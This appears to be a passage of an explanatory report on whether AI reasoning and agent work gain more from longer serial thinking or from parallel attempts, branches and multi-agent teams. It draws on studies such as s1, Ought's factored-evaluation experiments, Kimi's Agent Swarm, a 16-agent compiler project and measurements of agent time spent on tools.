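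Liu and colleagues cite both L1 and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) to support their claim about serial reasoning, but *s1* is weaker evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked examples. To make it think for longer, their program kept it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait". On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, doing this twice raised the score from 57.6 to 59.6 percent, a gain of four questions. Adding "Hmm" instead gave the same score. On the 2024 AIME, forced thinking raised the score from 50 to 56.7 percent, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and adding the word too many times could send the model into repetitive loops.

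A vote among up to 64 answers scored lower than the trained model's longer thinking, but those answers came from the original Qwen model, without the extra training, so the result shows only that a trained model can beat votes by an untrained one. When Muennighoff and colleagues ran 16 parallel attempts with the trained model, and used a scoring model to choose which partial solutions to continue, the AIME results were better than those from longer thinking. The longest single chains often failed because they exceeded the amount of text the model could handle, which happened on 12 of the 30 problems.

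Other comparisons favour separate attempts even when both methods use the same number of tokens. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion weights solved 53.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with 32 parallel attempts, compared with 30 percent with sequential thinking. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that parallel attempts did better in mathematics and coding, across several model families including Gemini 2.5. It attributes most of the gap to exploration, because a model that builds on its earlier work tends to try a narrower range of solutions than separate attempts do.

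### When longer thinking makes answers worse

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the "Wait" method on three small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. One of them normally wrote 385 tokens of reasoning for a school word problem from GSM8K.

| Method | Tokens of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thinking | 385 | 82.2% |
| Some forced thinking | 1,100 | 87.3% |
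| Much more forced thinking | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| Vote among separate attempts | 16,000 in total | About 92% |

Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early improvement was an illusion. Forced thinking makes the model's answers more varied, and they compare this to a distribution that spreads out around the wrong point. Imagine a darts player who aims at a point some distance D from the bullseye. A little more scatter brings more darts near the bullseye, but too much sends most of them far away. In their formula, the average reward is

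e<sup>−D²/2V</sup> / √(2πV)

where V combines the scatter of the throws with the width of the target. The reward is highest when V equals D². If the player already aims at the bullseye, D is zero and any extra scatter makes the score worse.

The model's answers became more varied as it thought for longer, but this probably doesn't explain the early gain. Voting among its answers reached about 92 percent accuracy, so the right answer must have been the most common one on about 92 percent of the problems. More variation should only lower accuracy on those problems, and the other 8 percent are hardly enough to explain a net gain of five points. The model therefore probably corrected some real mistakes.

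The later fall is good evidence that length alone doesn't help. These problems are short, and the program made the model continue long after it had finished them. L1 was trained to use a requested length, which may explain why Aggarwal and Welleck found the opposite.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, let models stop when they chose to. They collected 20 answers to each question from four reasoning models, then compared the answer with the shortest chain, the one with the longest chain and one picked at random. These are the averages for three mathematics contests:

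| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083 tokens) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| R1-670B | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

Harder questions needed longer chains of serial thinking. When R1-32B was right, it used an average of 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the questions and 14,400 on the hardest third. A chain may also be long because the model went wrong early and spent thousands of tokens trying to recover. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however" as signs of backtracking, and found an average of 352 in R1-32B's wrong answers and 95 in its right ones.

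They also trained a model on short chains to see whether brevity itself helps. It averaged 57.9 percent on the contests and used 5.8 percent fewer tokens than the same model trained on randomly chosen chains, which averaged 56.3 percent. Most of the gains from picking the shortest of 20 chains were much larger, which suggests that a short chain is mainly a sign that an attempt went well.

These experiments suggest that an attempt has to be long enough to get through the problem's dependent steps, and that beyond that length, extra computation is often better used on separate attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their mazes, although in their smallest models a longer chain still gave more accuracy per token.

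### Equal tokens and equal waiting time

The method that is more accurate for a given number of tokens may be slower. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of 3,600 tokens takes 36 seconds, while seven attempts of 512 tokens, about as many in total, take only five seconds if they run at the same time. In the L1 experiment, the long chain would usually be more accurate, but a user in a hurry might prefer the vote. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, the vote is both more accurate and faster. The forced chain takes 160 seconds, and 41 attempts of ordinary length take about four.

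In an ordinary transformer, one long chain takes more computation than many short attempts with the same total number of tokens, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones in its chain. A chip can also process the separate attempts together in a batch.

With a majority vote, the user waits for the slowest attempt, so adding attempts tends to lengthen the wait. Hassid and colleagues propose stopping every attempt once the first one or the first three have finished. Adding attempts then shortens the wait, because a quick one becomes more likely. For LN-Super-49B with five attempts, taking the first to finish cut the time almost in half compared with a vote, and accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. With R1-32B, a vote among the first three of five to finish took a third less time than waiting for all five, and was more accurate.

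Running many attempts in parallel and stopping when the first one finishes produces a single answer sooner, but uses many more tokens in total. The shortest of LN-Super-49B's 20 chains took 42 percent fewer tokens than a random chain. By the time it finished, all 20 attempts together would have produced about 142,000 tokens, nearly 12 times as many as one ordinary attempt. The speedup is also limited, because even the shortest chain can be long. The shortest of R1-670B's 20 chains averaged 12,750 tokens, which take more than two minutes to generate at 100 tokens a second.

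### Branching within one answer

Separate attempts repeat the parts of a solution that they have in common. Some researchers instead train a model to split its reasoning into branches where it can and then join them. If a problem requires the areas of three unrelated shapes, for example, the model writes a marker that opens a parallel block, and the software running the model starts one branch for each shape. Each branch can read everything before the split but not the other branches. Once all the branches finish, the model reads their results and continues in a single chain.

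When a model splits its reasoning into parallel branches, the waiting time depends on the longest path through them. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures the possible speedup by dividing the total number of tokens by the number on this path. It used GPT-5 to rewrite ordinary reasoning into branches, which gave about 2.6 branches per parallel block but a speedup of only about 1.35. The speedup fell to 1.22 in a second set of examples that the smaller trained model wrote itself, because that model had to decide where to split before it knew how the rest of the solution would go.

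If the branches in a block are equally long, Amdahl's law implies that about 42 percent of the tokens in the rewritten examples were in parallel blocks, compared with about 29 percent in the model's own examples. Even if the model could split those blocks into any number of branches, having 42 percent of tokens in parallel blocks would limit the speedup to about 1.7 times. But these percentages describe how one method divided up its training examples, and a better method might find more to do in parallel.

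*Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) argues that copying a teacher's sequential reasoning into a parallel format limits what a student model can learn. It therefore trains a model on the model's own successful branching answers, then uses reinforcement learning. It reports speedups of up to 4.6 times, but this maximum isn't directly comparable with ThreadWeaver's much lower average.

*Parason* (2026) uses branches both for different parts of a problem and for different attempts at the same part. With a limit of 2,048 tokens on the longest path, its model with 8 billion weights solved 34.7 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, up from 16.8 percent before reinforcement learning. Some of this gain may come from better reasoning in general. The comparison is still useful because it limits the length of the serial chain, which is what a user waits for.

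### Combining attempts and revision

Commercial systems also combine parallel and serial thinking. Google's Deep Think mode, for example, explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, give a detailed account of one such system, built at ByteDance for competitive programming. It runs up to 16 threads, each for up to 16 rounds:

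1. The model writes a program.
2. The same model judges the program several times, independently. If every verdict is favourable, the thread stops.
3. Otherwise, the model reads one of the unfavourable verdicts and revises the program.

When all the threads have finished, the system submits the program with the most favourable verdicts. It can't simply vote on the programs, because two correct programs may look completely different.

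On 456 hard problems, the system solved as many with one submission as the underlying model did with 16 attempts and a perfect judge to pick among them. It also beat GPT-5 at the high reasoning setting. But it used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. If the threads shared these equally, each would have 475,000 tokens, which would take at most about 80 minutes at 100 tokens a second. A single chain of the same total length would take 21 hours at that speed.

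Long chains are slow to train, which is another reason to use separate threads. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the average chain length, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the length by the same factor. With chains of about 100,000 tokens, one training step took around four hours on 256 A100 GPUs. Threads let the system use far more tokens on a problem than the team could practically train it to use in a single chain.

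*S* (2025) combines parallel attempts with repeated debugging, and its results also favour a mixture. On coding problems with R1-32B, the combination did 9.9 percent better than a vote and 15.6 percent better than debugging alone. The vote used 16 attempts while debugging alone started from one, so those two methods weren't compared at equal compute.

Choosing poorly among several attempts can lose many of the correct answers they contain. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five inexpensive models on 100 programming problems. For each problem, each model wrote three programs, then read them and chose one. Only 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. When Yang and colleagues instead chose from the same candidates the program that passed the most of the example tests published with each problem, 453 were correct, at a lower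 cost. In 61 of the models' failures, the model returned no usable choice even though the first available program was correct.

Without example tests, using a model to judge the answers worked about as well as voting. A judge with a fallback for failed choices got 186 of 292 right on sets of answers to mathematics problems, and voting on the same sets got 182. Extra attempts also didn't make the cheap models a substitute for a stronger one in mathematics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 76.7 to 86.7 percent with three attempts and a judge, at about 18 cents per problem, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 percent with one attempt at about 10 cents.

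Revision has its own risk, because a model can spoil an answer that was already right. Suppose a share p of first answers are right, and revision corrects a share r of the wrong ones and ruins a share d of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pd

Revision raises accuracy only if p, the share of first answers that are right, is less than r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and d is the share of right answers it makes wrong. If a model corrects 30 percent of its wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of its right ones, revision helps only while fewer than 75 percent of its first answers are right. As p rises, d must be smaller relative to r for revision to help.

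Separate attempts are harder to use when the model acts as it goes. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, models carried out tasks in simulated apps, where they couldn't undo a bad attempt and try again. They could still draft several plans and choose one before acting, but with the largest budget this raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate only from 48.7 to 50.6 percent. Stopping to review its progress every two steps lowered the rate to 34.4 percent.

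## Dividing one task among several agents

A team of agents can divide a question among its members, whereas separate attempts must each cover all of it. Usually one copy of a language model acts as coordinator, splitting the task into subtasks, giving each to an agent and merging the results. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and chooses the next action. Agents can work for hours and hand out subtasks of their own, which makes them more independent than the branches within a single answer.

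### A small task graph

Suppose an investor wants a report on a company. The table lists the subtasks, the time each takes and the others it has to wait for. The last column shows when each could finish if an agent were always free to start it.

| Subtask | Minutes | Waits for | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the report | 4 | Nothing | 4 |
| 2. Read four years of accounts | 20 | 1 | 24 |
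| 3. Search the news | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 4. Collect competitors' prices | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 5. Forecast profits | 10 | 2 and 4 | 34 |
| 6. Write the report | 6 | 3 and 5 | 40 |

The work is 60 minutes. The serial depth is 40 minutes, which is the length of the path plan → accounts → forecast → report. The best possible speedup is therefore 60/40, or 1.5, however many agents share the task. Two agents are enough to reach it, because one can collect the prices and search the news while the other reads the accounts.

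The coordinator can do better by splitting the longest subtask. If four agents each read one year of accounts, the reading takes five minutes instead of 20. The forecast now has to wait for the prices, which caused no delay before, and the depth falls to 28 minutes. Five agents can finish in that time, for a speedup of 2.1.

These figures leave out the cost of working together. The coordinator has to write instructions for each agent and read what comes back. If W minutes of work divide perfectly among n agents, and the coordinator spends c minutes on each agent, the task takes

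T = W/n + cn

If W minutes of work are split evenly among n agents, and a coordinator spends c minutes on each agent in turn, the task takes W/n + cn minutes. This is shortest when n = √(W/c). With 100 minutes of work and one minute of coordination per agent, the best team has ten agents and takes 20 minutes. A team of 100 takes 101 minutes, the same as a single agent. Four times as much work justifies only twice as many agents. The coordinator can appoint deputies to share the load, but information can get lost at each extra layer.

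If the agents talk to each other directly, the number of pairs grows even faster, from 3 among three agents to 45 among ten and 4,950 among a hundred. Agents also lose time when they edit the same file in incompatible ways, when one lacks information that another has, and when the whole team waits for its slowest member.

The software engineer Fred Brooks similarly argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding staff to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that build applications. As the team grew, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. If all the agents write at the same speed and share the work evenly, tokens per agent roughly indicate how long the job takes, so teams much larger than eight would have been slower. But the paper measured tokens, not time, and an average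 doesn't show whether one agent kept the others waiting.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition takes division much further. It is the hypothesis that many short-lived workers can do hard thinking together even if each sees only a small piece of the problem. Ought, a nonprofit research organization that set out to test the hypothesis, described the workers as agents who "don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018). Someone working on one part of a physics problem might not know that it has to do with physics.

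The hypothesis matters to a plan for training safe AI that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed. A model learns to imitate a person working for a short time, such as ten minutes, because examples of ten minutes' work are much easier to collect than examples of ten years' work. Copies of the model then work together on harder problems, a new model learns to imitate the group, and the cycle repeats. If some problems can't be divided among such workers, AI systems trained in other ways may be able to do things that systems trained this way can't.

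If the hypothesis is true, thinking could also be very fast. Suppose each worker splits its question into three smaller ones, and this goes on for ten levels, making a tree of 88,573 workers. The questions take ten turns to travel down, the workers at the bottom take one turn to answer, and the answers take ten turns to travel back up. If each turn takes ten minutes, the whole tree finishes in three and a half hours.

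But this assumes that a worker can ask all three questions at once. If each question depends on the previous answer, the worker has to wait for a whole branch of the tree to finish before asking the next question. The same tree then takes about 3.4 years, even though the pieces are just as small.

One early experiment divided each task into small pieces, with no parallel work. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles in the autumn of 2018. In one puzzle, players had to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player continued from the notes and code that earlier players had left. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

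The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten-minute turn. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Players made progress more easily when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

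Solving four out of 40 puzzles is a better result than it seems, because the players spent only 48 hours altogether, or about 72 minutes per puzzle. Many puzzles got no more time than one programmer might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare relay players with people working alone, and they concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient.

### Ought's trees

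Ought also began by having people break tasks down and solve the pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. In March 2019, Ought switched to dividing up the work of checking answers, since checking answers is often easier than finding them.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer. One was honest and the other was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to another judge, who again had to choose between an honest answer and a deceptive one. The experts couldn't misquote the review, so every dispute could eventually be settled by quoting the text.

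These trees also became too large. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without reaching a final choice. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore only one path through the tree. In the ten-level example, that would reduce the number of workers from 88,573 to 11. Following one path makes sense for checking an answer, because one bad step is enough to show that the answer is false, but a single path doesn't contain all the pieces needed to find an answer.

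Ought (2020) describes a more controlled test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the claim passed only if the combined verdict on every step was favourable. Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, with 2,722 judgments.

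| What the judges saw, one step each | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| The claim with smaller claims and quotations | 69% |

About half of the claims were true, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the improvement over guessing is modest. It also depends on the rules for combining judgments, which Ought chose after seeing the results. Other rules gave accuracies of 59 and 55 percent. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought noted that the results don't show whether the larger arguments really did better than the smaller ones.

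Ought planned to try deeper trees and longer texts. The researcher Wei Dai later wrote, in a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the results "do not seem very conclusive" and that there seemed to be no further updates. The experiments neither refuted factored cognition nor showed that it works for hard tasks.

### Whether some problems need one mind

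Critics of factored cognition agree that many problems divide well, as production does in assembly lines and competitive markets. They object that other problems don't, and that a plan to do all thinking in small pieces fails if even one necessary piece can't be made small. Some insights may come only to a person who has the whole problem in view, since nobody knows beforehand which facts belong together. A group can do anything one of its members can do by leaving the job to that member, but then one worker does a large piece of the thinking, which the hypothesis was meant to avoid.

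Supporters can reply that human organizations are a poor guide to what AI systems could do. Much of the waste in companies comes from people having different goals, and copies of one model might all have the same goal. Critics answer that even small companies whose staff share a goal have trouble finding out what each person knows. In a large tree of agents, a wrong but persuasive answer can also be passed up the tree, because each agent reports whatever seemed convincing.

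Ought's film reviews give some support to the objection. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The activists were in their twenties, but the review called them "rich kids" and "brats" because they were immature, and these words seemed to fit the claim. A reader could tell their age from details scattered through the text, such as one of them having finished college. The expert on the other side couldn't fit enough of these details into a 200-character quotation.

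A problem, like a deep circuit, is easier to divide when little information has to pass between its parts. The meaning of "kids" depended on much of the review, so splitting up the review destroyed that meaning.

However, a task that needs one mind may not need many steps. A transformer reads a whole review in the same number of rounds as a single sentence, so catching up on ten pages of notes takes a model far less time than it took the relay players. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can work with 256,000 tokens, or about 190,000 words, so there is little need to split its work into pieces of 650 characters. Most teams of AI agents give each member a large piece of the job and plenty of background. Their successes are good evidence that some tasks can be divided among a few capable workers, but weak evidence for factored cognition.

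### When teams beat a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the four kinds of team tested, agents worked separately and had their results joined at the end, reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or both reported to a coordinator and debated. All 260 combinations of model, team and task had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so a team couldn't win just by using more computation.

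The averages for teams with a coordinator were as follows:

| Tasks | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

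All four kinds of team did much better than a single agent in finance and much worse in Minecraft. Kim and colleagues looked at what the agents had done in each. To analyse a merger, one agent could study news about regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effect on the company's operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources in turn and didn't study any of them in enough depth.

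In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, putting the stone on the crafting grid and crafting the wall. For the same task, a team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check which materials were available and a third to do the crafting. The recipe took only one lookup and every agent could already see the materials, so the first two agents only added messages.

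The Minecraft result shows what happens when agents are made to split a task that has no natural divisions. It isn't quite evidence that every team would fail at a sequential task, because a sensible coordinator would have given the whole job to one agent. The teams also had no extra budget, so every message left less for reasoning.

It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks will divide well. Kim and colleagues gave each set of tasks a complexity score, partly to capture how much its steps depend on each other. Finance, the greatest success, scored 0.41, and Minecraft, the greatest failure, scored 0.42. Because the scores were so close, Kim and colleagues had to read the records to explain the difference in results.

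One study found that teams of agents seldom help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks, because there is less left to gain. This was the study's most robust statistical result, but it has exceptions. On office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9 percent, and a team whose agents debated one another scored 66.4 percent. The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

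The study didn't measure time. It did count turns, in each of which an agent reasons and gets a response. These are averages over all the tasks, for one agent and for two kinds of team with three members:

| Arrangement | Total turns | Turns per agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Three agents working separately | 11.4 | 3.8 | 37.0% |
| Three agents debating | 26.1 | 8.7 | 47.7% |

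If the agents all worked at the same time and every turn took equally long, the separate agents would finish in about half the time of one agent but fail more often. The debating agents would take slightly longer than one agent and succeed about as often. These results are averages over all six sets of tasks, so they obscure the sets that divide well.

Total turns grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents. At that rate, ten agents would need about 157 turns in total. Each agent would take about 16, more than twice as many as a single agent working alone. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller teams and combines data from teams that communicate in different ways. In a separate test with up to nine agents, the best number depended on the model. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with a coordinator gained little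 beyond five.

### Training a coordinator to save time

Kim and colleagues told their agents how to organize themselves, whereas Moonshot trained a model to decide when and how to divide a task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes Agent Swarm, a system in which a coordinator can create subagents and give them jobs that run at the same time. Training changes only the coordinator. If the subagents changed too, it would be hard to tell whether a failure was due to a bad plan or to bad work on one part of it.

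A coordinator that learns only from the success of the final answer can end up doing everything with a single agent, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Moonshot therefore added a reward for creating subagents. Because that reward can lead the coordinator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, Moonshot also rewarded subtasks that subagents complete. It gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero, so that by the end of training only the quality of the result counted.

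Training also limits the time a task may take, which Moonshot measures in critical steps. A task runs in stages. In each stage, the coordinator acts and may start a group of subagents, and the next stage begins when the slowest of them has finished. The number of critical steps is the sum over all stages of

coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent

Suppose the coordinator takes one step and starts three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. It then takes another step and starts four subagents that need 5 steps each. The total is 74 steps, but only 31 + 6 = 37 are critical, so the team is twice as fast as one agent. Adding more subagents alongside the one that needs 30 steps wouldn't help, but dividing its job into three parallel parts of 10 steps would cut the critical steps to 19 and make the team 3.9 times as fast. A coordinator trained under this limit therefore has a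 reason to find and shorten the longest branch.

Moonshot tested the result on WideSearch, where an agent has to collect many separate facts from the web. The score combines the share of wanted items the agent finds with the share of its items that are correct. A single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long as the swarm to reach the same score, and the speedup grew with the target score. As the target rose from 30 to 70 percent, the single agent's time rose from 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's rose from 0.6 to 1.6.

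It isn't entirely clear what Moonshot measured, because the technical report calls these figures savings in execution time, while the announcement on the Kimi website gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps. Some steps can take longer than others, so the two needn't match. The announcement also reports an 80 percent cut in total running time, or a fivefold speedup, in the company's internal tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

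Even at face value, the speedup is much smaller than the number of agents. Kimi K2.5 can create up to 100 subagents. By Amdahl's law, we would expect a speedup of 4.5 with that many if about a fifth of the single agent's time went to work that can't be divided. And WideSearch should suit a swarm unusually well, since one agent can look up a fact without knowing what the others have found. Kimi K2.6, the next version, can create up to 300 subagents, but the extra ones would save little time if the coordinator's steps and the slowest branch already take up most of the running time.

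The swarm also gave better answers, mostly because having a separate memory for each subagent kept it from running out of room, rather than because the subagents worked in parallel. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the swarm scored 78.4 percent and a single agent scored 60.6 percent. When Moonshot let the single agent clear out old material as its memory filled up, its score rose to 74.9 percent, which closed most of the gap.

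### Sixteen agents and one giant task

Collecting facts is easy to divide among agents, but writing software is harder because a change to one part can break another. Early in 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the copies worked for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code.

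The team had no coordinator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and chose its next task, usually the most obvious one. It claimed the task by putting a file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the system made one of them choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy and sent back the result. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

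This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of them, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile.

Progress stopped when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini describes this as "one giant task". All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than one.

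Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the cause. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in about ten rounds. Because each agent had a different selection of files, the agents found different bugs and could fix them at the same time.

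The kernel had many separate bugs, which looked like one task because the first bug to stop the kernel hid the rest. A task that seems serial may only lack a way to test its parts separately, and then a better test can speed it up more than extra agents would. However, some files worked on their own but failed in pairs, and the agents needed another method to find those. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones.

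The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, although it relied on GCC for a small part of the startup code on one of them. Carlini didn't give the same project to a single agent, so nobody knows how much time the other 15 saved. He also found the way to divide the kernel himself, and it worked only because a correct compiler, GCC, already existed. A team writing the first program of its kind would have no existing program to compare it with.

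## From faster thinking to faster action and research

Producing tokens faster shortens only the time an agent spends thinking. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, of which the agent spends 60 thinking and 40 running tools or waiting. A model ten times as fast does the thinking in 6 minutes, so the whole task takes 46 minutes, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the model thought instantly, the task would still take 40 minutes, or 2.5 times as fast.

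### How agents divide their time

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the model took between about a quarter and nearly all of an agent's time. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code with open models from Google and Alibaba on five sets of tasks. The model took 71 to 98 percent of the time, with the highest shares in data analysis. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) studied agents that operate desktop programs by looking at the screen. One of them spent 76 to 96 percent of its time on planning and reflection. *JS²* reports that the model's share was 99.9 percent for short programming exercises, where running the finished code takes almost no time, and 60 to 72 percent for web searches.

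Other studies found that agents spent most of their time outside the model. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed 144 software repairs and found that the model accounted for 40 to 45 percent of the time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, that involved finding and running a specialist program. Tools took more than half the time with every model, and 73 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.

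*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of everyday use, covering about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers, including the researchers, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Between a developer's request and the final answer, the model took 41 percent of the time and tools took 60 percent, with a slight overlap.

| Tasks | Model's share of time | Speedup if the model is 10 times as fast | Speedup if the model is instant | Source |
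|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming exercises | 99.9% | 9.9 | About 770 | *JS²* |
| Data analysis | 96–98% | 7.4–8.5 | 25–50 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Desktop programs | 76–96% | 3.2–7.4 | 4.2–25 | *OSWorld-Human* |
| Web searches | 60–72% | 2.2–2.8 | 2.5–3.5 | *JS²* |
| Developers' own requests | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Software repairs | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 | Zheng and colleagues |
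| Running scientific programs | 27% | 1.3 | 1.4 | Wiedmann and colleagues |

The speedups follow from Amdahl's law and assume that nothing else about the task changes.

The studies also count different things. Zheng and colleagues include the time to start the agent and its container (a sealed-off software environment), which made up 31 to 48 percent of the total. Excluding startup, tools took only 20 to 35 percent. The model's share depends on how fast the model is. If thinking takes 90 of a task's 100 minutes, a model ten times faster cuts the task to 19 minutes, but another tenfold speedup saves only about eight more.

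Producing tokens accounts for only part of the model's own time. A typical Codex step in Zhu and colleagues' record writes only 184 tokens, which take about three seconds at the measured speed. They estimate that the model takes another 3.1 seconds before it starts writing. On busy servers, requests also wait in a queue. When Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 32 agent sessions on one server for *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, the slowest 5 percent of requests queued for at least 7.9 seconds. Adding parallel processors can remove the queue and bring an answer sooner.

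Waiting times vary widely between requests. In Zhu and colleagues' record, the average request took 4.3 minutes, but half took less than 39 seconds. The median request had 29 seconds of model time and 0.3 seconds of tool time. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of calls but 85 percent of tool time. *SPORK* (2026) found a similar pattern in web research, where the median tool call took 1.2 seconds and the slowest 5 percent took 70 seconds or more. A faster model would therefore greatly shorten most requests but only slightly shorten the few that take longest.

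### Waiting for tests, experiments and people

Tests are often the slow steps in software work. In Zheng and colleagues' repairs, running tests took 73 percent of the time spent on shell commands with one model and 45 percent with another. *AutoRAGBench* (2026) had agents build systems that look up documents to answer questions. Three of the four models spent 60 to 77 percent of their time on testing, including waiting for results, and less than 10 percent on writing code.

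The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, started the most evaluation jobs, about 148 per system, yet waited an average of only 16 minutes per system for them. How long an agent waits therefore depends partly on whether it does something else while a job runs. Agents currently seldom run tools in parallel, and Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 tool calls per step.

Better thinking can also reduce the number of slow steps, an effect Amdahl's law leaves out. In at least 85 percent of Zheng and colleagues' repairs, the agent ran the same test three or more times in a row, and these repeats took 7 to 21 percent of the total time. Yuan and colleagues found that one Google model averaged 109 turns per task on one set of data problems, but only 18 when they let it reason before acting. Without reasoning, 95 percent of its 2,757 attempts to edit files failed. If a faster model uses some of the time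 it saves to plan more carefully, it may gain more than the table suggests.

Laboratory work is harder to speed up. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes need almost seven hours to turn one cell into a million, however quickly someone plans the experiment. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026) describes an agent that analyses data from neutron crystallography, a way of finding where the atoms in a crystal are. The agent cut the analysis from 435 minutes to about 90, including the time its user spent. But it sped up only the work done on a computer. If collecting the data had taken three days, the whole study would have finished only about 7 percent sooner.

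People are often the slowest part. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, 92 percent of the time was spent waiting for the developer, mostly because developers left sessions open for hours or days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each wait at an hour, the developer's share was still 64 percent and the model's was 15 percent. By that measure, an instant model would shorten a session by only about a seventh. The developers may have been doing other work or running other agents during the waits, so that time wasn't necessarily wasted.

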